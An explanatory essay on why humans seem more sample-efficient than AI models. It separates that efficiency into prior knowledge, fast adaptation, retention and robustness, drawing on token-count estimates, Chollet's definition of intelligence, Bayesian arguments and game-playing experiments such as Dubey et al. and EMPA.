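# Sample efficiency in humans and AI: priors, in-context learning, weight updates and robustness

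## Four capacities inside "learning like a human"

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. By this measure, people appear to be far ahead of artificial intelligence. A teenager has read and heard a tiny fraction of the text used to train a large language model (a program that reads and writes text, such as ChatGPT), yet can still cope with new subjects, jobs and rules. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that current models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new cases.

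In Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever credits human learners with several abilities. People learn fast and from little. A fifteen-year-old knows much less than a model, he says, but knows it more deeply and would not make the mistakes that models make. He describes a programming session in which the model fixes a reported bug but introduces a second one, then brings back the first when the user reports the second. People also need less supervision. A learner driver, for example, can sense how badly a drive is going before anyone grades it. He calls the robustness of people's skills "really staggering". Patel instead separates how much data a learner needs from how hard it is to teach the learner what one wants. A senior researcher can train a junior by talking and by showing how he works, whereas a model needs someone to build it a course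 of exercises with checkable answers.

Sutskever offered no measurements. He treated the gap as obvious and said he had opinions about the principle behind human learning, but declined to give them. His claim is therefore the judgement of an unusually well-placed researcher about the models of late 2025. The phrase "models do not learn like humans" also covers at least four abilities that need not go together: what a learner knows before the first example, how fast it adapts to the current task, how well it keeps what it learned, and how well the skill holds up in unfamiliar conditions.

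### The raw numbers

The usual evidence for the gap is a comparison of word counts. Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years, that comes to about 210 million words (2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18), in line with his total of about 200 million by adulthood. Developers count training text in tokens, the units of text a language model processes, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Patel estimates that the most capable models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he puts the difference at "close to a million fold".

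That headline figure is near the top of a wide range. Dividing ten trillion tokens by 200 million words gives a ratio of 50,000, a hundred trillion gives 500,000, and the ratio reaches a million only at two hundred trillion. Patel also counts each word as one token. His 200 million words are about 270 million tokens, which lowers every ratio by about a quarter. Later in the essay he describes people as thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient, which fits the evidence better.

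Neither number in the division is well known. Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret. Developers of open models have disclosed about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 and for DeepSeek-V3, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. These figures are collected in a 2026 LessWrong essay arguing against Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text by human writers exist, after adjusting for quality and repetition. A developer who wanted to train on hundreds of trillions of tokens would have to use most of that text, repeat parts of it, or find other material.

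The number of words a person hears and reads while growing up varies widely. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that a keen reader takes in 400 million words by the age of twenty, assuming a soft upper limit of a million words of speech a month plus two or three books a week. For someone who grows up hearing 100,000 words a month and does not read, he estimated 30 million. Frank notes that even a child who gets far less language than others can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

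At the other extreme, *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?*, an essay on a personal website, counts the tokens of a hypothetical office worker who deals with language all day as 197,000 a day from work documents, television, music and social video, 51,000 from conversation, and 133,000 from inner speech. The total of 381,000 a day comes to about 1.4 billion tokens in ten years, five times what Patel allows for a whole childhood. The figure is meant as an upper bound, and it is a generous one because the worker produces the inner speech and a third of the conversation herself. Without the inner speech, the ten-year total falls to about 900 million.

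| Estimate of one person's language | In tokens | 15 trillion training tokens are larger by | 300 trillion are larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, little speech and no reading, to age 20 | 40 million | 375,000 times | 7.5 million times |
| Patel, to adulthood | 270 million | 56,000 times | 1.1 million times |
| Frank, rich speech and heavy reading, to age 20 | 530 million | 28,000 times | 560,000 times |
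| *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?*, ten working years | 1.4 billion | 11,000 times | 215,000 times |

Even in the comparison most favorable to the model, it has seen about ten thousand times as much text as the person. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025) expresses the same kind of count as time, estimating that someone learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At Patel's 2,000 words an hour, that is roughly a trillion words, so the estimate probably assumes a smaller training set than those of the newest models.

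Children take in sensory data as well as words, and estimates of how much vary widely. Patel thinks that sensory experience might bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would cut the ratio to between a hundred and ten thousand for training sets of ten to a hundred trillion. The LessWrong essay uses the signal leaving the retina, about ten million bits a second, to estimate that a twelve-year-old has received about fifteen times as much information through the eyes as a text corpus of 40 trillion tokens contains. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, thinks the raw bit rate is close to meaningless because most visual input is redundant. For example, a person sitting in a room looks at nearly the same scene for hours. Gwern, Patel and Byrnes all note that people born without sight or hearing are generally about as intelligent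 as anyone else. That is a strong reason to doubt that the volume of sensory data explains the gap, though it leaves open how much the senses help those who have them.

Experience in games can be measured in hours of play. AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program, reached Grandmaster level in the strategy video game StarCraft II. Its developers first trained it to imitate 971,000 human games, about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game, and then had versions of it play one another. The DeepMind researchers did not report how many years of play this second stage involved, so the LessWrong writer estimated it from their published set-up. Twelve training groups each produced about 25,000 new game steps a second for 44 days, and each step covered 0.369 seconds of game time. That comes to 4.2 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 13,300 years of play, whereas a person can become competitive at the game in well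 under one year.

The 13,300 years are an estimate of the combined experience of all twelve groups, or about 1,100 years each. The human figure is also too small, because a newcomer to StarCraft inherits openings and tactics that other players worked out. Gwern suggests comparing the experience of game-playing programs with all the games that human professionals have ever played.

### How a language model learns

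A neural network is a very large formula, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in it. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use.

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the text. The network receives a passage from an enormous corpus and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The error is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the correct token, so a probability of 0.01 gives an error of 4.6 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.7. An algorithm then calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and moves the weight a very small step that way. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. They don't have to choose the text with much care, which Sutskever considers one of the method's main strengths. Predicting text well takes some grasp of grammar, facts and how people reason, so the network learns a good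 deal of each.

Fine-tuning trains the same network further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Patel describes the industry that supplies these examples, in which lawyers write realistic securities filings, consultants write template market research, and specialists turn old documents into polished Word files. He says each skill requires at least hundreds of such experts.

In reinforcement learning, developers supply a problem and a way of scoring the answer, and training makes actions more likely when they led to reward. The model produces a complete attempt, called a rollout, which may run to thousands of steps. A grader scores the result, and training uses that score to adjust the weights behind every step, whether the step was good or bad. In the basic form that Sutskever describes, the model learns nothing until the attempt is over. It also has to reach a correct answer by chance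 occasionally, because otherwise there is no success to reinforce. This is one reason developers generate many rollouts for a single problem.

The remaining route uses the model's context and leaves its weights unchanged. The context is the text the model works from, including the user's instructions, any documents and its own output so far. Each new token depends on all of this text, so a page of instructions can change the model's behaviour at once. When the context improves the model's performance, researchers call this in-context learning. The improvement is lost when the session ends, unless someone saves the text and supplies it again.

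### A new employee and a private notation

Suppose a freight company writes its orders in its own code. `4P>LYN~2` means that four pallets go to Lyon and may arrive up to two days late. A new employee has never seen the code, and nobody outside the company uses it.

She can already read, she knows what pallets and deadlines are, and she expects an arrow to point at a destination and a sign to keep its meaning from one day to the next. All this is part of her prior, which is everything that favours some hypotheses over others before the first example, whatever its origin. Researchers also call it inductive bias. Suppose the sign `~` could mean any of 1,024 things, all equally likely, and each example rules out half of those that remain. A learner then needs ten examples to find the meaning, or two if background knowledge has already cut the list to four. A language model's prior comes mainly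 from pre-training, which will also have covered pallets, arrows and abbreviations for cities.

In the first hour a colleague shows her six orders with their meanings. By the fourth order she has worked out the `~`, and by the end of the hour she is writing orders herself. This is fast adaptation, and the model's counterpart is in-context learning. We can test it by pasting the same six orders into the model's context and seeing how soon it writes correct ones.

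A month later, after a holiday and two weeks on the invoices, she still reads the code without looking anything up. This is retention, or how much of what was learned remains once the context is gone and other things have been learned. The direct way for a model to retain something is a weight update, which changes its weights by training on new data. The company could instead store the six orders in a file and put them into the context every morning. The work might get done just as well, but the model would be learning the code again each day.

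Then an order for fresh fish arrives as a photograph of a smudged, handwritten slip, with `~20` at the end. She can roughly guess what the smudge hides, realizes that fresh fish shouldn't arrive twenty days late, and phones the sender. Her skill has held up under changed conditions without her learning a new rule. This is robustness, which researchers also call out-of-distribution generalization.

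A colleague with the same schooling might learn the code in the same hour and remember it as well a month later, yet copy `~20` into the schedule, so that the fish spoils. The two would get the same marks on any test made of ordinary orders. The colleague has three of the capacities but lacks robustness, and nobody could have told this from how fast he learned in the first hour. Sutskever gives a similar example. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever says models are like the first student, only more so.

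A learner can also have some of these capacities without the others. A clerk who learned the code every morning, handled the fish correctly and forgot everything overnight would lack only retention. Gwern points out that a language model can memorize whole pages of text after one pass in training, which hardly any person can do, and that people generalize more reliably even though they forget most of what they read.

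The lifetime token counts mostly reflect the prior. The employee took in her 200 million words before her first day at the company, and the model was trained on its trillions of tokens before anyone showed it the code, so the ratio of the two counts does not show how many example orders either would need. AlphaStar's 13,300 years cover both building a prior and learning the game, since the program had to discover through play much that a human beginner already knows. Patel's more pointed complaint is that a pre-trained model still needs a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, while an educated person does not. Yet according to the LessWrong essay, a leading model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its context, and by that test it does not look slow.

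## How to measure the four capacities separately

A model that reads an unfamiliar notation after one example may learn very quickly, or it may have met so many similar notations in pre-training that one example was enough to show it which of them applied. The number of examples can't distinguish these cases, so we need a measure that also accounts for the learner's priors.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

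In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposed measuring a system's intelligence by its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. By this measure, a chess program's intelligence depends on how little prior knowledge and practice it needed to play well, not on how well it plays.

Scope is simply the set of tasks on which we judge the system. The other terms are amounts of information, and Chollet measures them against the length of the shortest program that would solve the task to the required standard. Priors are the share of the solution that the system held before it started. Experience is the information in the training examples that bears on the solution and that the system did not yet have, added up example by example. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the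 examples leave open, so it is zero if the test merely repeats them. For one task and one course of training, the core of the score is

generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Chollet multiplies this by the required level of skill and by a weight for how much the task matters. He then sums over the possible courses of training, weighting each by its probability, and averages over the tasks in the scope.

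Suppose two programs study the same examples, which contain half of what a solution needs, and both programs already have the other half. Generalization difficulty and priors are then both 0.5. The first program learns everything in one pass, so its experience is 0.5 and its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The second learns a tenth of the solution on each pass and needs five passes. The experience from each pass equals the part of the solution it lacked before that pass, so its total experience is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.5, and its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.25. Both programs reach the same skill, but the second scores half as much because it learns less of what each pass offers.

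ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded to run tests built on this definition, says that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited priors or training data. For the freight company's order code, a developer could write the rules into a program or train the program on a million solved orders. Either program would decode ordinary orders perfectly, but we would not know how well either would handle the next company's code.

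Nobody can apply the formula directly, because no general procedure finds the length of a shortest program. As a practical substitute, Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of abstract puzzles. He listed the priors a solver needs and kept them as close as he could to the ones people are born with. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer discussion, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. Comparing learners doesn't require settling that question, only accounting for their priors and experience.

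### What a prior is worth in examples

Probability theory can be used to work out how many examples a prior is worth. One kind of learner starts with a list of possible rules and a probability for each. It predicts by averaging the rules' predictions, weighted by those probabilities, and after each example it shifts probability away from the rules that predicted badly. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) call this average a Bayes mixture in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*.

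The learner's surprise at an outcome is −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability it had given to that outcome. Developers minimize the same error in pre-training, measured in a different unit. The surprise is 0 bits for an outcome given probability 1, and 1 bit for an outcome given probability 1/2. Surprises over a sequence of outcomes add up to −log₂ of the probability that the learner gave to the whole sequence.

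Let p be the prior probability of the true rule. The probability the learner gives to the whole sequence is the sum, over all rules, of each rule's prior times the probability that rule gives to the sequence. If the true rule is deterministic, it gives the sequence probability 1, so its term is p. The other terms can't be negative, so the sum is at least p. Total surprise is therefore at most log₂(1/p) bits, however many examples follow. If the true rule involves chance, the same limit applies to the learner's extra surprise compared with someone who already knew the rule. Hutter showed in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that closely related limits on a Bayes mixture's expected loss are tight, and that no other predictor can have significantly smaller limits.

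Suppose a learner considers 2²⁰ rules, a little over a million, and starts with all of them equally likely. Each example is a yes-or-no answer that rules out half of the remaining wrong rules. A second learner works the same way but starts with a probability of 1/16 on the true rule. The table gives the probability each learner assigns to the true rule as examples come in.

| Examples seen | Flat prior over 2²⁰ rules | Prior of 1/16 on the true rule |
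|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.0015% | 52% |
| 7 | 0.012% | 90% |
| 16 | 6% | 99.98% |
| 20 | 50% | over 99.99% |
| 23 | 89% | over 99.99% |

The flat learner needs 20 examples to reach even odds and the informed learner needs 4, which matches their limits of 20 and 4 bits. Counted in examples, the informed learner is five times as sample-efficient, but both use the same method, and the flat learner makes the same progress sixteen examples later. Rathmanner and Hutter state a related limit on errors. The probability that the learner gives to the wrong answer, summed over all steps, never exceeds ln(1/p), which is 13.9 for the flat learner and 2.8 for the informed one. In this example the actual totals are about 10.2 and 2.2.

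A rule with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the examples show. A flat prior is a milder handicap, and the number of examples it requires depends on how many rules are possible. The LessWrong essay against Byrnes claims that a flat prior over a vast space of hypotheses makes even simple tasks require an enormous amount of data. Twenty examples are enough for a million rules. But suppose each case has twenty yes-or-no features and the learner counts every possible way of sorting the cases as a separate rule. There are then 1,048,576 different cases and 2 to the power 1,048,576 rules, so identifying one rule takes over a million bits. Under a flat prior on all of those rules, no case carries any information about another, and the learner has to see every one. A commenter on the essay replied that Solomonoff induction, an ideal learner whose prior favours short programs, needs little data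 unless the thing to learn is complicated. Another reader added that it does this with a very uneven prior, and it also requires infinite computation.

The number of examples that a better prior saves also depends on how informative each example is. If each example rules out only 1% of the remaining rival hypotheses, the learner with an informed prior needs about 270 examples to reach even odds on the correct one, and the learner with a flat prior needs about 1,380.

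For a real learner we can't look up p, but we can measure surprise. In prequential scoring, we ask the learner for a prediction with probabilities before revealing each answer, then score the prediction by how surprising the answer was. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that the total surprise is the area under the learning curve, which plots surprise against examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) gives a formula that splits this area into the surprise that the finished learner would still have had on the same examples and the excess that came from not having learned yet. Suppose a learner's surprises over six examples are 3, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, or 7.5 in total. The finished learner would have had 0.5 bits of surprise on each example, or 3 in total, so the excess is 4.5 bits. An ideal learner that gave the rule a prior of about one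 in 23 would have an excess of at most 4.5 bits. A real learner with a better prior but a less efficient way of updating could have the same excess, so the area alone can't separate prior from adaptation.

### Four readings of one experiment

An experiment with the freight code can separate the four capacities. We write several hundred orders that the company never issued and test the learner on a hundred at a time. We don't tell it which answers were right, so that it learns as little as possible from the test.

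The score before any example reflects the prior. We then show solved orders one by one and test after each, and the slope of improvement measures adaptation. To measure retention, we clear the context, give the learner other work for two weeks, and test again without examples. To measure robustness, we test on a changed version with smudged slips, signs in a new sequence and a few impossible delivery dates. With a model, we can run every test in a copy of the session and then discard the copy. People remember being tested, so experiments with people need separate groups.

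Now suppose we run two invented learners through it. The veteran has studied thousands of freight codes, and the newcomer has seen none.

| Orders decoded correctly out of 100 | Veteran | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any example | 82 | 10 |
| After six examples | 90 | 90 |
| Gain per example | 1.3 | 13.3 |
| Two weeks later, context cleared | 82 | 70 |
| Changed version, after six examples | 35 | 80 |

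An ordinary benchmark would report only the second row, where the veteran and the newcomer tie. The fourth row is also misleading, because the veteran scores 82 to the newcomer's 70 but has kept none of its gain from the examples. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends dividing the later gain by the immediate gain, with both measured against a matched learner that never had the examples. The veteran gained 8 orders immediately and has kept 0, while the newcomer gained 80 and has kept 60, or three quarters. If the immediate gain was zero, the ratio is undefined, and the learner failed to learn rather than to remember. The survey also recommends reporting the length of the delay and how much the work in between resembled or contradicted the lesson, since time and interference harm retention in different ways.

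The slope needs a correction too, because the veteran could improve by at most 18 orders and the newcomer by as many as 90. Counting the examples each learner needs to reach a fixed score is safer, as is using tasks on which both start near the bottom of the scale. A high final score does not imply a steep slope, even among current models. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on games with hidden rules, and the highest-scoring model did not improve the fastest.

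*Prospective Learning* (The Future Learning Collective, 2022) formally defines error on the changed version. Classical learning theory averages a learner's error over training examples and test cases drawn from the same distribution, while the out-of-distribution form uses one distribution for training and another for testing. The group observes that this formula doesn't include time, so a learner could minimize the error and then overwrite everything it knew. This is a good reason to measure retention separately. An experimenter must also decide whether to change the rule or only how the orders look. If the company redefines `~` to mean days early, the learner should drop what it knew about that sign and keep the rest. If a slip is only smudged, it should keep everything. A low score could also mean that the changed version is harder, which we can check by teaching it from the start to a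 similar learner.

All learners should see the same examples in the same order, because a learner given uninformative examples may look slow. But this design doesn't measure how well learners choose their own examples. The Future Learning Collective divides learning for an uncertain future into continual learning, constraints (which include priors), curiosity and causal estimation, and this experiment doesn't measure curiosity. A commenter on the LessWrong essay thinks curiosity matters a good deal, because people can seek out the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, while pre-training consists mostly of text that others wrote. A second run in which learners may ask for any example would show how much they gain from choosing.

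*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the first half of this design. The researchers gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks from four settings, including repairing one code library and fixing faulty queries to one database. Tasks in a setting shared hidden structure, such as how the database is organized, so earlier tasks could help with later ones. The model made a first round of sixteen attempts at each new task. The researchers scored only this round, before the model could learn from it, and used any further rounds on the same task only as extra experience. They repeated every sequence in five different orders. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time when it carried nothing forward. Keeping records of past attempts in the context raised this to 49.4% under the best policy, and adding weight updates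 through reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%.

The researchers scored the model on each task before it had adapted to that task, so the gain of 20.6 points measures what it learned from earlier tasks through its context. Weight updates added another 2.2 points for this model and this number of tasks. The researchers never removed the records afterwards, so the combined score doesn't measure retention, which a test with the context cleared would measure.

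### What distorts the readings

Tasks the model saw in training inflate its score before it gets any examples. They also steepen the learning curve, which is harder to notice, because a few examples can remind the model of something it already knew. Mirtaheri and colleagues' baseline of 28.8% covers what the model could do unaided, but their tasks came from public benchmarks, so some of the later gain could come from such reminders. New tasks with invented rules control for this fairly well. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) offers two simple checks for experimenters who have to use old material. It studies an agent that translates database code from one system to another and keeps a memory of past jobs. The first check is to count how many of the correct answers in the test also occur in the training material, because differently worded questions may share an answer. The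 second is to plot the score of a program that merely copies beside the learning curve, and to claim no learning for any gain that copying would beat. When the researchers applied these checks to their first study, an apparently positive result turned into no evidence of learning.

*The format* of a task can favour people or models. People see an ARC puzzle as a coloured picture, whereas a language model may get it as rows of numbers. One commenter on the LessWrong essay cites work that treats ARC as a vision problem, and Li and colleagues make a similar point about ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version. Perception then affects the measurements of all four capacities, because a learner that grasps the rule may still fail by misreading the grid. An experimenter can give both sides a control task in the same format with nothing to learn, such as copying a grid or listing its objects, and exclude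 the puzzles on which either side fails the control. Presenting the same rule in several formats also helps. Neither remedy is complete, since a format that both can read may still suit one better, and text would favour the model.

A strong prior can look like fast learning, and a test given before any examples won't always reveal it. In the Bayesian example, the informed learner put 6% on the true rule and the flat learner put one in a million. A test that records only each learner's best guess would probably give both the lowest score, and the informed learner would then appear to learn five times as fast. Recording probabilities instead of guesses shows the difference. We can often read these directly from a language model, and we can ask people to place bets. Another control is to teach each learner a natural rule and a strange one, with the same number of possible alternatives for each.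 If a learner is quick only with the natural rule, most of its speed came from the prior. Researchers have done something like this with people by masking the familiar objects in a video game.

Another approach is to match the priors instead of removing them. Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's thirty hours of driving practice with a self-driving car's entire training, because the teenager already has years of experience with the world. He proposes giving a general learning algorithm the equivalent of eighteen years of virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by thirty hours in real cars with minimal instruction. He maintains that no algorithm known today would then drive like a person. The essay's writer agrees that some ideas are still missing, but gives about 60% odds that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a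 person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has run either experiment.

*Computation can replace data.* A program can go over the same text four times, or practise in a simulator it has learned, and so need fewer outside examples. Byrnes and the essay's writer disagree about whether this extra practice counts as experience. Byrnes's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go from 40 million games against itself. He says he would still care about the 40 million even if someone showed that it needed only a hundred games from outside and could have played the rest "in its head". He also argues that people replaying a memory aren't attending to their senses, so for them replay takes the place of new data instead of adding to it. He agrees that such tricks are useful to a developer who is short of data.

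We don't have to settle this to measure it. An experimenter can report outside examples and total practice as separate numbers, along with the computation used, and can hold computation equal when comparing machines, as the survey of agent memory recommends. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave every method the same limits on each attempt, but the model attempted each task in rounds of sixteen, and even one round is far more tries than a new employee gets. We can count the examples we show people, but not how much they practice in their heads. One commenter asked Byrnes whether people might run simulations below awareness, perhaps orders of magnitude faster than real life. Byrnes doesn't find that plausible, but no measurement in this experiment could settle the question.

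## What people know before they start

Experimenters cannot remove what a person already knows, but they can make some of it useless. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) did this with a small platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and carries it to a door. The researchers asked players to finish as quickly as possible but did not tell them the goal, and the game gave no points along the way. Most adults can guess the goal at a glance. The researchers then redrew the game in several ways that made this guess fail, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

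### A platform game without its clues

The table gives the averages for each version. The last column counts the different positions that players reached, which shows how much they had to explore.

| Change to the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Positions visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders look normal but need an odd sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
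| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks stand among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues about objects are masked together | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

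Knowing that keys open doors saved players time, but the much more basic assumption that anything that stands out from its surroundings is worth a visit saved them more. Players who saw only plain blocks couldn't tell which one was the key, and only 42 of the 120 reached it before the door, but they could still go from block to block and try each one. Once decoys covered the platforms, they no longer knew where to go next. Players were slowed nearly as much when they could no longer assume that things that look alike behave alike, because they had to discover each ladder separately.

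In the hardest version, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the route. So many quit that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The average finishing time of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty because it excludes people who gave up.

These players could still use a lot of what they already knew, because things fell downwards and the left arrow moved the figure left. The LessWrong essay against Byrnes adds that they had ordinary eyesight and a sense of how to find their way around a space, and that they expected objects to persist and events to have causes. They also knew they were playing a game that somebody could finish. In separate versions, the researchers turned the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversed the arrow keys. Each change raised the time to about three minutes. The researchers also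 built a version that masked the visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. They tried it only on themselves and found it extremely hard, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

Redrawing a game might also make it harder to see, regardless of what the player knows. To check this, the researchers made similar changes for a reinforcement-learning program with a curiosity reward, given for reaching situations whose outcome it had predicted badly. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for any such program. People needed about 3,000 inputs to finish the small game with its normal pictures and about 6,500 with meaningless textures. The program needed about 4 million with either version. Masking what the objects were, where they were, or which surfaces one could stand on made no significant difference to the program's performance.

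The program took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers suspect the cause is its convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors to every part of an image and so treats similar-looking things similarly. Even a program that starts "from scratch" has a prior if its designers chose an architecture that suits pictures.

In the small game, people needed about 1,300 times fewer inputs than the program, and about 600 times fewer once the pictures had lost their meaning. Masking every visual cue in the larger game slowed people elevenfold. The two games differ, but as a rough guide, if the same factor applied to the small game, people would need some 33,000 inputs, still about 120 times fewer than the program. The remaining gap could come from the priors that the researchers left intact or from a better way of learning, and we can't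 tell which from this experiment. It does show that a large part of human speed in such games depends on knowledge that can become useless when the game is drawn differently.

The same knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues placed a robot and a princess on the screen and hid rewards in the empty space. All thirty human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

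### An agent with the concepts built in

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) took the opposite approach and gave a program, the Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent (EMPA), some of the knowledge people bring to games. For comparison, 300 people played 90 simple Atari-style games, with 20 players per game. Every object was a plain coloured block, and the colours varied between players, so nobody could recognize a key by its appearance. Even so, people typically learned a game within a few minutes, or several hundred actions.

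EMPA starts with a vocabulary for describing games. A game contains different kinds of objects, which may stay still, move in a straight line, wander at random, or chase or avoid another object. Apart from this movement, things change only when two objects touch, and the same two kinds always affect each other in the same way. There are fourteen possible effects, such as bouncing, teleporting, destroying and collecting. A game ends when all objects of a particular kind are gone.

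The program considers possible sets of rules in this vocabulary and, after each step, shifts probability towards those that predicted what happened. Suppose its figure touches a blue block and the block disappears. The program can then eliminate rule sets in which blue blocks kill the player, but whether clearing all the blue blocks wins the game remains uncertain. EMPA uses the most probable rules to simulate sequences of actions before choosing one. Its planner also rewards progress towards a goal and contact between kinds of objects that have not yet touched, so it will cross a road full of cars to touch a distant block it has not yet tested.

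With ten kinds of objects there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules, and Tsividis and colleagues gave them all the same prior probability. Identifying the right set still takes only about 125 bits of information, so a learner that gained one bit from every eight steps would know the rules after a thousand. The flat prior over every way of sorting cases, discussed earlier, required over a million. EMPA's advantage therefore comes from its vocabulary, which excludes nearly all the strange games that a learner without it would have to consider.

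To measure learning, the researchers multiplied the share of a game's levels that a player completed by the number of levels completed per step. A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, and one who wins four in the same time scores 0.0032. EMPA's score was between a tenth of people's and ten times theirs on 79 of the 90 games, and higher than theirs on about two thirds. EMPA therefore learned about as fast as people across the whole set, but could be much faster or slower on a single game. Double DQN, a standard deep reinforcement-learning program, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while Double DQN needed 250,000 steps to win the first two and never won the third.

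Tsividis and colleagues say this comparison is not a contest, because programs like Double DQN still act at random during the first thousand steps and were not designed to learn quickly. They also acknowledge that EMPA had help. It received a list of the objects, their positions and their interactions, so it did not have to interpret a picture. The games were written in the language EMPA uses for its hypotheses, so the true rules were always among its candidates. The researchers leave open whether the approach would work where the games and the language match less closely. EMPA still needed planned exploration to do well. When the researchers replaced it with random moves, EMPA failed badly on many games, because random moves rarely lead to a key, then a door, then the prize behind it.

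A commenter on the LessWrong essay cited EMPA as evidence that much of people's learning speed comes from their priors. Someone else objected that EMPA has no bearing on the gap because the essay is about deep learning and EMPA isn't a deep-learning system. The first commenter replied that if ordinary Bayesian methods match people once they have people's assumptions, then people's speed may not require an unusually good learning method. The commenter added that people lose much of their advantage when an experimenter disables those assumptions, as Dubey and colleagues did.

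EMPA shows that good priors, together with planning and purposeful exploration, are enough for human learning speed in one narrow class of games. That undercuts the claim that such speed must come from some unknown algorithm. It doesn't show that people learn as EMPA does, and it gives little evidence about whether a neural network could acquire equivalent priors from data. Tsividis and colleagues expect that one might, and hope that others will try.

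Later agents start with fewer of EMPA's advantages. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that starts from pixels and groups them into objects by colour and position. It models each object's motion as a switch between simple patterns, such as falling or bouncing, and learns what happens when objects come close to one another. In ten games it outperformed deep reinforcement-learning programs within 10,000 steps. However, its developers made the games, which match its priors by having single-colour shapes and only occasional contact between objects. The agents in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) carry abstract concepts over from earlier games. Instead of relying on a fixed vocabulary of rules, they write short programs for the details of a new game, such as a rule that "up" moves the figure up unless something solid is in the way.

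### What evolution could have passed on

Programmers gave these agents their priors. A popular view is that evolution gave people theirs, by pre-training us over billions of years. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the genome is too small for this. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, whereas the weights of a leading model take up terabytes.

The genome holds about 0.75 gigabytes, not the 3 gigabytes Patel gives. He allows a whole byte for each of its roughly three billion base pairs, but each is one of four possibilities and so needs only two bits. If the brain has 100 trillion connections between neurons, as he assumes, the genome has one bit for about every 17,000 of them. It can't store their individual strengths, so people can't inherit anything like the factual knowledge in a language model's weights.

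This does not rule out an inherited prior, because a useful prior can be tiny. The list of object types and contact effects in EMPA's vocabulary would fit on a few pages, and it saves the agent a great deal of experience. Whether genes can build an idea such as "object" into a brain is a biological question that we can't answer by counting bytes. Patel thinks evolution probably found good hyperparameters (settings a developer fixes before training, such as network size) and good loss functions (formulas for the error that learning reduces).

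Dubey and colleagues point out that the priors whose removal hurt their players most appear earliest in life. Babies expect objects to move as connected wholes by about two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they recognize individual objects quickly only at around eighteen months to two years. A prior that appears at two months has had little time to be learned, which hints that it may be partly innate. However, some learning is possible by then, and the ranking covers only a handful of priors.

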